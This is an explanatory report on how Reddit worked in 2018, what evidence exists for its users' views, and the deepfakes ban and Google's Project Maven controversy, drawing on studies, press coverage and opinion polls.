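# Reddit and AI risk in 2018: deepfakes, Project Maven, the OpenAI Charter and OpenAI Five

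## Reddit in 2018 and the evidence for what its users said

Reddit is an American website, launched in 2005, where users run their own discussion forums. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of academic work on the site, reported that it was the sixth most visited website in the world in February 2018, with 234 million unique users.

Four stories about artificial intelligence (AI) made news that year, each touching a different worry about the technology. A deepfake is a video or image in which machine learning puts one person's face on another's body; the word comes from a Reddit username, and the early deepfakes were mostly pornography. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, uses machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google held a contract to help. OpenAI, an AI research company, published a Charter of principles for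 developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The same company built OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. In order:

- 7 February: Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with nearly 90,000 subscribers, under a revised rule on involuntary pornography (sexual imagery made or posted without the consent of the person shown, fakes included), as Vice reported in *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018).
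- March: The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Maven, as Gray recounted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018).
- 9 April: OpenAI published its Charter.
- 1 June: Google told employees that it would not renew the Maven contract.
- 25 June: OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five had started to defeat amateur human teams.
- August: OpenAI Five played a team of strong players on 5 August and then professionals at The International, the game's annual championship.

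### How Reddit works

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each with one subject and a name in the form r/name. Users follow subreddits rather than people, which Medvedev and colleagues identify as the main difference from Facebook or Twitter. A post has a title and either a link or the user's own text. Users can comment on the post or reply to earlier comments, which creates a tree of replies. A post and its comments together form a thread.

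Registered users can vote any post or comment up or down, and its score is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes. Posts with high scores rise in the feed until newer ones displace them. High-scoring comments also appear above low-scoring ones within a thread, according to *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019). So a visitor who reads the top of a thread sees the comments that earlier voters liked.

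Several findings that Medvedev and colleagues collect count against treating a Reddit score as a poll of users. One research team logged every click and vote of 309 Reddit users for a year. It found that 16 per cent of them produced more than half of the interactions, and that for 73 per cent of the posts they voted on, the users had looked only at the title. Another team found that high-scoring comments tend to arrive early in a discussion, so the score partly reflects when a comment was posted. In an experiment on a similar platform, researchers gave some comments an artificial first vote. Users corrected the false downvotes, but the false upvotes attracted more upvotes. Reddit also deliberately blurs the scores it publishes to hinder spam bots, so they are not exact.

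Two groups of people can remove what users write. Moderators are volunteers who set and enforce the rules of a single subreddit, while administrators are Reddit employees who enforce the site-wide rules. Reddit described this division in a 2024 filing to the state of California. Administrators banned r/deepfakes, but most removals are smaller and come from moderators. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) points out that in the archive most researchers use, a comment that a moderator took down appears only as "[removed]". Later readers can count such comments but cannot read them. If moderators removed the angriest replies to a post, the archived thread looks calmer than the discussion was.

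### Who used it

The best figures come from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its long-running series on social media has no Reddit figure for 2018, but a survey of January and February 2019 is close enough. In it, Pew Research Center found that 11 per cent of US adults used Reddit, very unevenly spread:

| Group of US adults | Share using Reddit, early 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Men | 15% |
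| Women | 8% |
| Ages 18–29 | 22% |
| Ages 30–49 | 14% |
| Ages 50–64 | 6% |
| Ages 65 and over | 1% |
| High school or less | 6% |
| Some college | 14% |
| College graduates | 15% |

Because the population has about as many women as men, these shares imply that nearly two in three American users were men. Another Pew survey, from the summer of 2018, found that Reddit had by far the most male audience of the sites it covered and the highest share of users who saw news there, as Axios (2018) reported. Earlier Pew research, which PBS covered during the 2016 election campaign, found that Reddit's users were younger, more male and more liberal than the public. All these findings cover only Americans, but Reddit has readers around the world.

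Today's Redditors are a poor guide to those of 2018. The share of US adults on the site rose from 18 per cent in 2021 to 26 per cent by 2025, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025).

The people who comment are a further selection from the people who visit. To comment on a thread about Google and the Pentagon, someone has to use Reddit, come across the thread and care enough to write. If anyone is to read the comment later, moderators also have to leave it up. None of these steps is random. People are more likely to write if they have strong feelings or free time, or if they expect the subreddit to agree with them. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, drew a random sample of 7,400 accounts and found that a small number of users produced a large part of the content. A hundred comments may therefore come from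 far fewer than a hundred people.

### Getting the comments in bulk

Until 2023, Reddit gave unusually open access to its data through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs request posts and comments directly. Jason Baumgartner used it to build an archive called Pushshift. Reddit numbers its posts and comments in sequence and writes the numbers in base 36, using the ten digits and the twenty-six letters. Baumgartner's software could therefore work through the numbers a hundred at a time, converting them to base 36, requesting the matching items from Reddit, and storing whatever was public.

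*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 651.8 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2.9 million subreddits. It runs from June 2005 to April 2019, so it covers all of 2018. By late 2019 more than a hundred peer-reviewed papers had used the data.

The Reddit archive was not quite complete. Reddit numbers its items in sequence, so a missing number may mean a missing item, and Gaffney and Matias used this to look for gaps. They found at most 0.043 per cent of comments missing up to February 2016. By June 2017 the number missing had grown to about 36 million, with around 1 per cent lost each month and the losses concentrated at particular moments. They judged the risk greatest for studies that follow individual users or map who replies to whom, moderate for studies that count participation, and small for those that only train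 software on the text. A 1 per cent loss hardly matters for finding out which arguments appeared after a news event, unless a gap falls in that week. Their check stopped before 2018, so it doesn't show how complete the record of that year is.

In April 2023 Reddit announced limits on its API, aiming to stop other companies from training AI models on its data for free. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), the terms that took effect on 1 July allowed registered programs 100 free queries a minute and charged third-party apps that needed more $0.24 per thousand calls. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would keep free access. But researchers who needed old threads could no longer get them from the Pushshift archive. Its current terms of use, *NCRI Reddit Access*, allow only Reddit moderators to use it, and only for moderating. In Fast Company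 Middle East's *Why Reddit’s decision to cut off researchers is bad for its business*, Sarah Gilbert and Brandi Geurkink, who both work on researchers' access to data, complained that scholars now depended on copies passed around by file-sharing, with no assurance of their quality or legality. Pushshift had, however, kept posts that their writers had deleted and was slow to honour removal requests, which Reagle's *On TheoryOfReddit* lists among the stated reasons for cutting it off.

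Reddit's official API is poorly suited to historical work. *PETLP* (2025) describes a June 2023 test on 18 current-affairs subreddits in which the API returned few posts older than about six months. Reddit has since announced a research programme with the non-profit OpenMined, but a speaker at an internet research conference in October 2025 said that it had failed to materialise, according to Snurb's notes on the talk, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025). Researchers still use the old files, as *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) did with a Pushshift collection that ends in December 2022. A study of the 2018 threads is therefore still possible, but it has become awkward to do and harder for others to check.

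### What each kind of evidence can show

Press reports are the quickest source and the least systematic. When Vice covered the ban of r/deepfakes, it mentioned that some users had expected the forum to survive because other sites hosted the actual videos. The article establishes that the belief existed but not how many people held it, and a journalist looking for a telling comment has good reason to leave out the dull ones.

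A close reading of one thread reveals things that counting misses, such as sarcasm or an argument that changes as people answer it. It can establish the range of positions people took and the reasons they gave. But a thread belongs to one subreddit, has one title, and usually runs for only a day or two. The same news may draw quite different replies on a programming forum and a gaming forum.

Software can analyse more comments than anyone could read. Topic modelling, a common technique, sorts texts into themes by the words that occur together. It can show that a theme took up more of the discussion in one month than in another, but it is much worse at showing which side people were on. It may group comments defending the idea of consent with comments mocking it, because both use the same words. The results also depend heavily on how researchers chose the comments. *The Moral Foundations Reddit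 Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) presents 16,123 comments collected to help train software that detects moral language. For most subreddits, the researchers kept only comments with a score of at least 10. They then drew half of the collection from the 5 per cent of comments that a program had rated most moral in tone. This suits their purpose, but the share of moralising comments in the collection does not show how common they were on Reddit.

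Opinion surveys are the one kind of evidence here that supports a statement about a whole population, and the reason is random selection. Suppose a pollster draws 2,000 people at random and half of them say that they oppose military AI. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. In about 95 of 100 such samples, the sample's figure would land within 2.2 points of the population's. This is a realistic size: Pew's social media survey of January 2018 had 2,002 respondents, as MarketingProfs reported. Real margins come out somewhat wider, because pollsters weight the answers to make up for groups that respond less often. For a Pew survey of 5,107 adults in July 2019 the formula gives 1.4 points, while the margin stated in eMarketer's *US Social Media Users, by Platform, July 2019* (2019) was 1.7.

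Suppose a researcher reads all 582 comments on one thread and finds that half of them oppose military AI. The formula gives a margin of error of 4.1 points, but that figure is meaningless here because the formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random and independently of one another. These commenters chose themselves, some of them wrote several times, and many were answering each other. The result has no sampling error as a description of the thread, since the researcher read every comment. As an estimate of what Reddit's users think, let alone the public, it could be wrong by any amount in either direction. Reading more comments would not fix this, because 50,000 self-selected commenters can be as unrepresentative as 582.

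Survey respondents answer the questions the pollster thought of, so surveys seldom show what people would have brought up unprompted. A survey of the general public also can't separate Redditors from other respondents unless it includes a question about Reddit use.

The remaining evidence is what people wrote elsewhere, on blogs and other discussion sites. Some of it is better informed than anything likely to appear in a large subreddit, and it shows which arguments were in circulation. But it can't stand in for what Reddit's users said, even when it comes from a site much like Reddit. Medvedev and colleagues describe Hacker News, a forum for technology news, as very similar to Reddit in its design, but that doesn't mean the two sites had the same users.

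Of the four stories, only the deepfakes one has substantial direct evidence of what Reddit users said, from press accounts and studies of their comments. There is little direct evidence for OpenAI Five. No study or press report of Reddit's reaction to Project Maven or the OpenAI Charter has been found, and the threads themselves have not been read, so what Redditors said about either is unknown.

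## Deepfakes: the ban, the reaction and the studies of Reddit comments

The user who gave deepfakes their name posted his early videos in r/CelebFakes, a subreddit where people shared Photoshopped pornography of celebrities. Vice came across his work in December 2017, and within weeks his fans had set up r/deepfakes. In early January another user released FakeApp, a program that made deepfakes much easier to produce, according to *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018), a report from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. By early February r/deepfakes had about 90,000 subscribers.

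Other companies acted before Reddit did. In late January the chat service Discord shut down a group that was spreading the videos, reportedly after Business Insider contacted it (Sophos News, 2018). Twitter, Pornhub and Gfycat then announced bans. Gfycat's ban mattered to r/deepfakes because members used the site to host their clips. The Week's *Deepfakes*, citing BBC News, describes growing pressure on Reddit to follow.

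Reddit introduced a rule on involuntary pornography in February 2015, in response to the spread of celebrities' private photographs. Anyone could ask Reddit to remove a link to a nude or sexual image of them posted without permission, according to Swinburne University's *Reddit tackles 'revenge porn' and celebrity nudes* (2015). The rule referred to images "of you", which did not clearly cover an image in which only the face was the complainant's.

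In early 2018 a single Reddit rule covered both involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors. At around 1 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 7 February, an administrator announced that Reddit was splitting the rule in two, and r/deepfakes disappeared at about the same time. DW dates the ban to Thursday, but Vice reported it on Wednesday, and Reddit's statement dates the new rules to 7 February.

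Under the ban, Reddit also closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, whose members had for years made fakes with Photoshop rather than machine learning. It left r/FakeApp, r/SFWdeepfakes and r/videofakes open because they carried no pornography ("SFW" means "safe for work"). The ban therefore applied to sexual imagery without consent, whatever software produced it, rather than to deepfakes as such. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Reddit also prohibited malicious impersonation, including by deepfake, but still allowed satire and parody, as Sophos' *Reddit bans ‘impersonation,’ but satire and parody are still OK* explained.

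### How users reacted to the ban

DW called the reaction mixed and quoted four users. One saw no problem with the images if they were clearly fake. Another complained that Reddit tolerated videos of people being murdered but not fake pornography. A third accepted the ban but thought Reddit had enforced its rules only because of the publicity, and wanted the company to admit it. The fourth was alarmed by the technology: "I do not think we're ready for the implications of this software." DW reported that some users supported the ban, but none of the four argued that it was right in itself.

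Loveridge (2018), writing for Anime News Network, likewise found users in the announcement thread who dismissed Reddit's new rules as a public relations move. Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli (2021), in *Dealing with deepfakes*, studied the thread more systematically, through a close reading of 582 comments. They used situational crime prevention, a framework from criminology that looks for ways to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. They adapted its catalogue of 25 techniques to online platforms and used it to analyse what users said about Reddit's management.

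According to the study's abstract, users found the rule change sudden and poorly reasoned. They complained that Reddit enforced its rules inconsistently and without transparency, and that it tended to act only after problems arose. The researchers concluded that enforcement seemed to depend more on outside pressure, such as press coverage or financial concerns, than on a firm commitment to preventing harm.

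These complaints are hard to sort into support for the ban and opposition to it. A user who writes that Reddit hosts far worse material may want Reddit to remove that too, or to leave deepfakes alone. Some commenters do seem to have wanted more removals, because the shortcomings listed in the abstract include Reddit's rigid attachment to free expression, even for illegal and demeaning content. But the abstract gives no count of either group. The framework also focuses on failures of management, so it would tend to bring out criticism of Reddit more than opinions of deepfakes. The announcement also covered sexual content involving minors, with a provision on anime images, so some of the 582 comments may have been about that.

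Even so, the suspicion that Reddit was reacting to publicity appears in all three accounts. That makes it the best-supported finding about the reaction in February 2018, though the accounts may draw on some of the same comments.

### What people posted in r/deepfakes

The commenters on a site-wide announcement were a different group from the people who made or requested deepfakes. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) is the best source on the people who made or requested them. It covers 1,256 threads recovered from the Pushshift archive, dating from 14 December 2017 to the day of the ban. Topic modelling gave incoherent results, so one of the researchers labelled the threads by hand.

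| Subject of thread in r/deepfakes | Share of threads | Share of comments | Average upvotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical help | 49.2% | 51.0% | 3.6 |
| Requests for deepfakes | 17.6% | 9.1% | 3.9 |
| General discussion | 11.4% | 19.8% | 25.0 |
| Sharing finished deepfakes | 4.2% | 4.7% | 21.6 |
| The subreddit itself | 4.1% | 8.7% | 41.1 |
| Sharing source material | 3.2% | 2.5% | 15.0 |
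| Unknown | 10.3% | 4.2% | 6.3 |

Most of the forum consisted of requests for help with software. The 27 threads about ethics, which the table counts under general discussion, averaged 31.1 comments, compared with 8.3 for technical threads. They made up 2 per cent of the threads but received about 840 comments, or 8 per cent of the total. So members of r/deepfakes were arguing about whether deepfakes were acceptable before Reddit banned the forum.

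The archive is only a partial record of what users argued. It recorded how many comments each thread had, but the text of the comments from the final month is missing, and users or moderators had removed an unknown number of threads before the archive copied them. Timmerman and colleagues judged the remaining text too fragmentary for a study of opinions. About 1,500 accounts appear in it, a small fraction of the subscribers. Even allowing for the gaps, most subscribers probably came to look and never wrote anything.

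### Why the larger studies disagree

Several teams have since collected large numbers of Reddit comments about deepfakes, and two of them reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Are Deepfakes Concerning?* (Gamage, Ghasiya and colleagues, 2022) described Reddit conversations as "pro-deepfake". It found that users worried about how believable the fakes were, but that the community supported making and sharing them and was building a marketplace regardless of the consequences. *From Laughter to Concern* (Benakanahalli Nagaraj and Kengeri Kiran, 2024) instead found persistent negative sentiment, which spiked after well-known cases of misuse.

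Two further studies used related methods. *Moral intuitions behind deepfake-related discussions in Reddit communities* (Gamage, Ravinthran and Sasahara, 2023) measured moral language. *Generating a Deepfake Frame* (Zhou and Qiao, 2024) looked at a handful of very popular threads and found mostly neutral or negative attitudes.

| Study | Material | Period | How the researchers chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
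| Gamage and colleagues, 2022 | 6,638 posts, 86,425 comments | 2018–2021 | Conversations related to "deepfake" |
| Gamage and colleagues, 2023 | 101,869 posts and comments | 2018–2022 | Conversations related to "deepfake", from Pushshift |
| Benakanahalli Nagaraj and Kengeri Kiran | 4,015 posts, 93,775 comments | 2018–February 2024 | Deepfake subreddits and keyword searches, without sexual material |
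| Zhou and Qiao | 15,132 comments | 2022–2023 | Comments on 20 of the most popular posts |

Zhou and Qiao used a topic-modelling program called BERTopic, as did Benakanahalli Nagaraj and Kengeri Kiran. The way it works helps explain why the results differ. The program turns each comment into a long list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds dense clusters of comments and picks out words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others. A researcher reads those words and decides what the cluster is about.

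Topic modelling involves a good deal of judgement. Zhou and Qiao's program first produced 154 topics, and they adjusted its settings until it gave 16. One of the 16 was about cigarettes and vaping. Another had religion among its leading words, but its typical comments included "jesus christ lol". Topic modelling also doesn't show whether the commenters approved of deepfakes.

For attitudes, Benakanahalli Nagaraj and Kengeri Kiran relied on VADER, a program that scores comments with a word list. Each word on the list has a rating for how positive or negative it is: "great" has 3.1 and "horrible" has −2.5. VADER adds up the ratings in a comment, with adjustments for things like negation and capital letters, and squeezes the sum *s* into a range from −1 to 1:

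score = s / √(s² + 15)

A comment whose only rated word is "horrible" therefore scores −2.5 / √(6.25 + 15) ≈ −0.54. "This technology is horrible" gets this score, and so does "The lighting is horrible" from a hobbyist who loves deepfakes and wants a better one. The program measures the tone of the words but does not identify what the writer is unhappy about. A comment condemning a scam counts as negative even if its writer enjoys deepfakes in comedy videos.

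Zero scores are ambiguous too, because a comment with no rated words also scores zero. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) applied VADER to YouTube comments on deepfakes and found a median score of about zero for most of the period, which the researchers took as a sign of an evenly divided audience. Spelling mistakes and slang add to the problem, which is why Zhou and Qiao trained a statistical classifier instead of using a word list.

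Gamage and colleagues' 2022 finding that Reddit was pro-deepfake rests on different evidence. They combined topic modelling with qualitative coding, in which researchers read and label texts, and their conclusion relies on the fact that users were creating, sharing and trading deepfakes. A polite request for a face swap is part of that activity, but VADER would score it as close to neutral, so the two conclusions could both be true of the same comments.

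The samples also differ. Benakanahalli Nagaraj and Kengeri Kiran left out sexual material, and with it the threads where people were most likely to trade pornographic deepfakes. Their data also run two years longer than the other team's. Their example of a spike in negative sentiment comes from those later years, in January 2024, when sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Zhou and Qiao's negative result is even less surprising, because many of their 20 posts were about misuse. One reported a state law against sexual deepfakes of children, and another was about a streamer who had watched deepfake pornography of women he knew.

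The moral-language study has the same weakness as VADER. It used a dictionary that links words to "moral foundations", broad concerns such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal, and measured how strongly each post's vocabulary matched them. An automatically generated summary of the paper gives care and harm as the most common foundation and reads this as sensitivity to other people's needs. That reading is too generous, because "This will ruin her life" and "nobody gets hurt, so relax" both use the language of harm, but only the first shows concern for someone else. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) repeated a study of moral language on another subreddit, using a trained language model instead of a dictionary related to this one, and got significantly different results.

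Very little of this can be dated to 2018. Benakanahalli Nagaraj and Kengeri Kiran broke their topics down by year and found that early conversations were about sharing tools and expressing concern about the technology, which fits press accounts from February 2018. They say negative sentiment was present throughout but give no figure for 2018. The "pro-deepfake" finding combines data from four years, most of them after Reddit expelled the largest group of enthusiasts.

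### Where the banned community went

Members of r/deepfakes were looking for other places to gather before the ban, and some moved to Discord channels and websites of their own. The most important of these, MrDeepFakes, began on 15 February 2018, eight days after Reddit closed the subreddit. It hosted pornographic deepfakes and a forum.

For a few years the forum was much quieter than r/deepfakes had been. It averaged 724.5 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5 per cent of the subreddit's January 2018 peak, according to Timmerman and colleagues. In August 2018 one member lamented that the community had lost many people because of the bans. This suggests that the ban did real damage, although the comparison leaves out people who went elsewhere.

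Timmerman and colleagues nevertheless treat the ban as a cautionary tale. Reddit had removed technical help and pornography together, and both reappeared on a site mainly for pornography, so anyone who wanted help with the software for a harmless project now had a reason to go there. The researchers read 148 threads from the site's forum and found that many members saw the forum as their only viable option and distrusted outsiders. A vocal group thought it unethical to make pornography of people without their consent. Others replied that a video does no direct harm, or that face-swapping was just the old practice of photo editing applied to video.

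MrDeepFakes had grown to 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion total views by November 2023, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3 per cent were women. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but 271 of these people fell far short of its threshold for fame, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. Most of the site's growth came after 2021, when interest in sexual deepfakes was rising generally, so it is weak evidence of the ban's effect. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, when its operators announced that a service provider had permanently cut them off.

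### Later posts on Reddit, and the law

People now turn to Reddit for help with deepfakes of themselves or someone they know. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, found 134 posts about specific cases, spread over 54 subreddits. Bystanders wrote 45.5 per cent of them, victims 32.1 per cent and perpetrators 22.4 per cent. Many of the bystanders were women who had discovered that a boyfriend or husband was making deepfakes. In half of the posts the perpetrator had targeted a friend or acquaintance, and 27.6 per cent involved strangers.

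None of the 134 posts dates from 2018, and 85 are from 2024. Le and Döring used Reddit's own search function in late 2024 and early 2025 and could find only posts that were still there, so the lack of posts from 2018 doesn't mean that there were no victims on Reddit that year.

They also read 269 comments in seven of the threads and found that the replies varied widely depending on who had started the thread. Victims mostly got sympathy and practical advice, though a few commenters told a woman whose partner had made fake images of her that this was not really wrong. When a man confessed his guilt, commenters encouraged him to become a better person. Another man wrote excitedly about making deepfakes of his friends, and many commenters asked which tool he used, while some supplied instructions.

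American law offered victims of deepfake pornography little help in 2018. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Wired that such imagery "falls through the cracks", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Reddit bans ‘deepfakes,’ pornography using the faces of celebrities*. She argued that constitutional free speech protections made a ban difficult because the body shown was not the victim's own.

Congress addressed much of that gap with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, expressly including realistic computer-made forgeries. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Like Reddit's 2015 rule, this process depends on someone finding the image and complaining. The criminal provisions apply to publishing and threatening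 to publish, so they don't cover a man who makes fake nudes of his friends and keeps them to himself, as some of the perpetrators in Le and Döring's study did.

The European Union has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban began to apply under the EU's AI Act in December 2026, the European Commission announced that month.

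## Project Maven: the employee protest and what surveys add

No study or press report covers Reddit's reaction to Project Maven. The nearest research is *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), which applied topic modelling to Reddit comments about AI posted after ChatGPT's release, more than four years after the protest. The most widespread topics were AI consciousness, the AI industry and job automation. There is much more evidence about the views of Google's employees, thousands of whom objected to the contract, and of the American public, whom pollsters questioned about AI in the summer of 2018.

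### What Google supplied

The Pentagon's drones were recording so much video that its analysts struggled to keep up. Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 to have software examine some of the footage, according to Gray. Google signed its contract that September. Google's software picked out objects such as trucks and flagged images for a person to review. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, called this "low-res object identification" in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018).

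According to Gizmodo, Google said it provided only open-source software, which anyone may copy and use. Its employees' letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), described a "customised AI surveillance engine". Both descriptions could be accurate, because engineers can adapt open-source software to one customer's footage. If Google withdrew, the Pentagon could go on using the software but would lose the engineers who knew it best.

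### The letter and Google's reply

Many Google employees first heard of the Project Maven contract in late February 2018, and Gizmodo made it public on 6 March. By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel Maven and adopt a public, enforced policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

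Greene had already assured staff that the software would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees answered that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. In a passage quoted by WSWS (2018), a socialist news site, they wrote that Google was building the technology for the military and that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". They also worried about Google's reputation, warning that it would join the ranks of defence contractors such as Raytheon. They argued that its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its reach into billions of lives set it apart from other firms (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

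A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo in March that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". In April the company added that it was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. Neither statement contradicts the employees' main argument. The software did not fire weapons, but an analyst could use it to locate a truck and pass the location to someone who did, and Google's assurances did not cover that step. Greene came close to conceding the point in June, when she wrote that Google could not control all "downstream uses" of its technology. The employees and the company disagreed mainly about how far a supplier is responsible for what its customer does with its technology.

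In April Greene told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without any. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) takes this account from the news site Defense One. The protest continued, and by mid-May nearly 4,000 employees had signed the petition and about a dozen were resigning.

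Gizmodo spoke to several of the employees who were leaving. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could get someone killed, and some wanted Google to do no military work at all. They also complained that executives had become less open with staff, and Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference contributed to their decisions to leave.

Outside Google, the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking other large technology companies to refuse Pentagon work. Researchers published an open letter warning of a "dangerous alliance" between the technology industry and one country's military.

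### What Google conceded

On 1 June Google told employees it would not renew the contract. On 7 June it published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The employees got less than they had asked for. Google did not cancel the existing contract, which was due to expire in 2019, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). It also continued to offer the armed forces other services, such as cybersecurity and healthcare technology. Kelleher (2018) called the new commitment "vague" in a Fortune headline.

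In October, however, Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, as *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts. By then staff were also protesting against a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained that relying on employees to stop one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### The case against withdrawing

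Three weeks after Google's decision, *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published in Nature, made the opposing case. Its author, who had led a study for the US intelligence agencies, thought the military would adopt AI as inevitably as it had adopted electricity. He argued that this would bring ethical and technical risks, and that the armed forces would need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits. On this view, if a company withdraws, others will still build military AI, and may do so less carefully.

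Work, Maven's founder, argued that the technology might save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. According to TechSpot's *Founder of Project Maven 'alarmed' at Google's decision to walk away*, he also accused Google's staff of a double standard, saying they had not objected to AI work in China even though he expected its results to reach the Chinese military.

The strength of this case depends on what a supplier's engineers can influence. They can help a system misidentify fewer objects, which could spare civilians. But they don't choose the targets or write the rules for strikes, so their presence would have little effect on the use that the employees feared most. The employees only partly answered the point that someone else would do the work. They wrote that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon made Maven no less risky for Google, but this answer concerned Google's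 reputation and left open whether people living under the drones would be any safer.

### What the public thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June 2018. Google published its principles on the survey's second day. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel, selected 2,000 who matched a sample of the population by gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers.

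Each respondent saw five institutions, drawn at random from 15, and rated their confidence in each to develop AI in the public's interest. The scale ran from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). The averages appear in GovAI's *Appendix C*, from the Oxford research centre where Zhang and Dafoe worked:

| Institution | Average confidence | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US military | 1.56 | ±0.07 |
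| University researchers | 1.56 | ±0.07 |
| Technology companies | 1.44 | ±0.07 |
| Google | 1.34 | ±0.08 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | ±0.07 |

In percentages, 49 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military and 44 per cent in technology companies. The military's lead over Google is 0.22 points. If the two groups of respondents are treated as separate samples, the margin of error for that difference is

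√(0.07² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.11,

so the lead is unlikely to be chance. Americans trusted their military with AI somewhat more than they trusted Google, which should worry anyone who assumes that the public shared the employees' objections. Still, someone can trust the military in general and dislike a particular drone programme.

Each respondent also rated five problems that AI might cause, again drawn at random from a list of 13. Autonomous weapons came third for importance, with an average of 2.58 out of 3, behind data privacy (2.62) and cyber attacks (2.59). The ranking means little, because all 13 averages fell between 2.47 and 2.62. Respondents put the chance that autonomous weapons would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years at 55 per cent, narrowly the lowest of the 13, and the chance worldwide at 62 per cent. The question described robots that attack without human control, whereas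 Maven's software flagged images for a person to look at, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of Maven.

### How the wording changed the answer

Brookings, a Washington research institute, asked about military AI more directly. It polled 2,000 adult internet users from 19 to 21 August 2018. Google donated the use of the survey platform, which Brookings says did not influence the questions or the findings. Brookings asked whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be "if we know adversaries already are developing them". In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked 3,128 adults a similar pair of questions, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

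| Survey and question | For | Against | Unsure or no opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings 2018, AI for warfare | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| Brookings 2018, if adversaries are developing it | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup 2025, AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup 2025, if another country is developing them | 53% | not given | not given |

Brookings' summary gives opposition as 39 per cent, but the detailed answers add up to 38 per cent (27 per cent "definitely no" and 11 per cent "possibly no"). C4ISRNET (2018), a military technology site, also reported 38 per cent.

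Adding the clause about adversaries raised support by 15 points, far more than sampling error could explain in a poll of this size. Opposition fell by 13 points, while the unsure group barely shrank. Many opponents apparently objected to the United States going first.

The second question also gives respondents only a reason to say yes. An experiment within the June survey shows that a different argument can lower agreement. Everyone read that the United States and China were spending billions on an AI arms race. Some respondents, chosen at random, then read one of three short articles described in GovAI (2019). One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all. Only the Musk article clearly reduced agreement that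 the country should invest more in military AI. The article urging investment made little difference, perhaps because the introduction had already mentioned China.

Gallup's 14-point rise is almost the same as Brookings' seven years earlier, so the effect of mentioning a rival looks dependable. Levels of support and opposition are harder to compare. Both were higher in 2025, but Gallup asked about weapons rather than warfare and used a different kind of sample, so the two polls don't show that opinion hardened.

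### Why none of this can stand in for Reddit

The signatories were employees judging their own employer, with their jobs and professional reputations at stake. Just under 5 per cent of staff signed the petition, based on Nature's figure of 85,000 employees, and nobody knows how many of the rest agreed with it but kept quiet.

The surveys cover a broader group, but neither 2018 survey reported results for Reddit users. If Reddit use in June 2018 matched the 11 per cent Pew found in early 2019, about 220 of Zhang and Dafoe's 2,000 respondents used Reddit, but there is no way to identify them.

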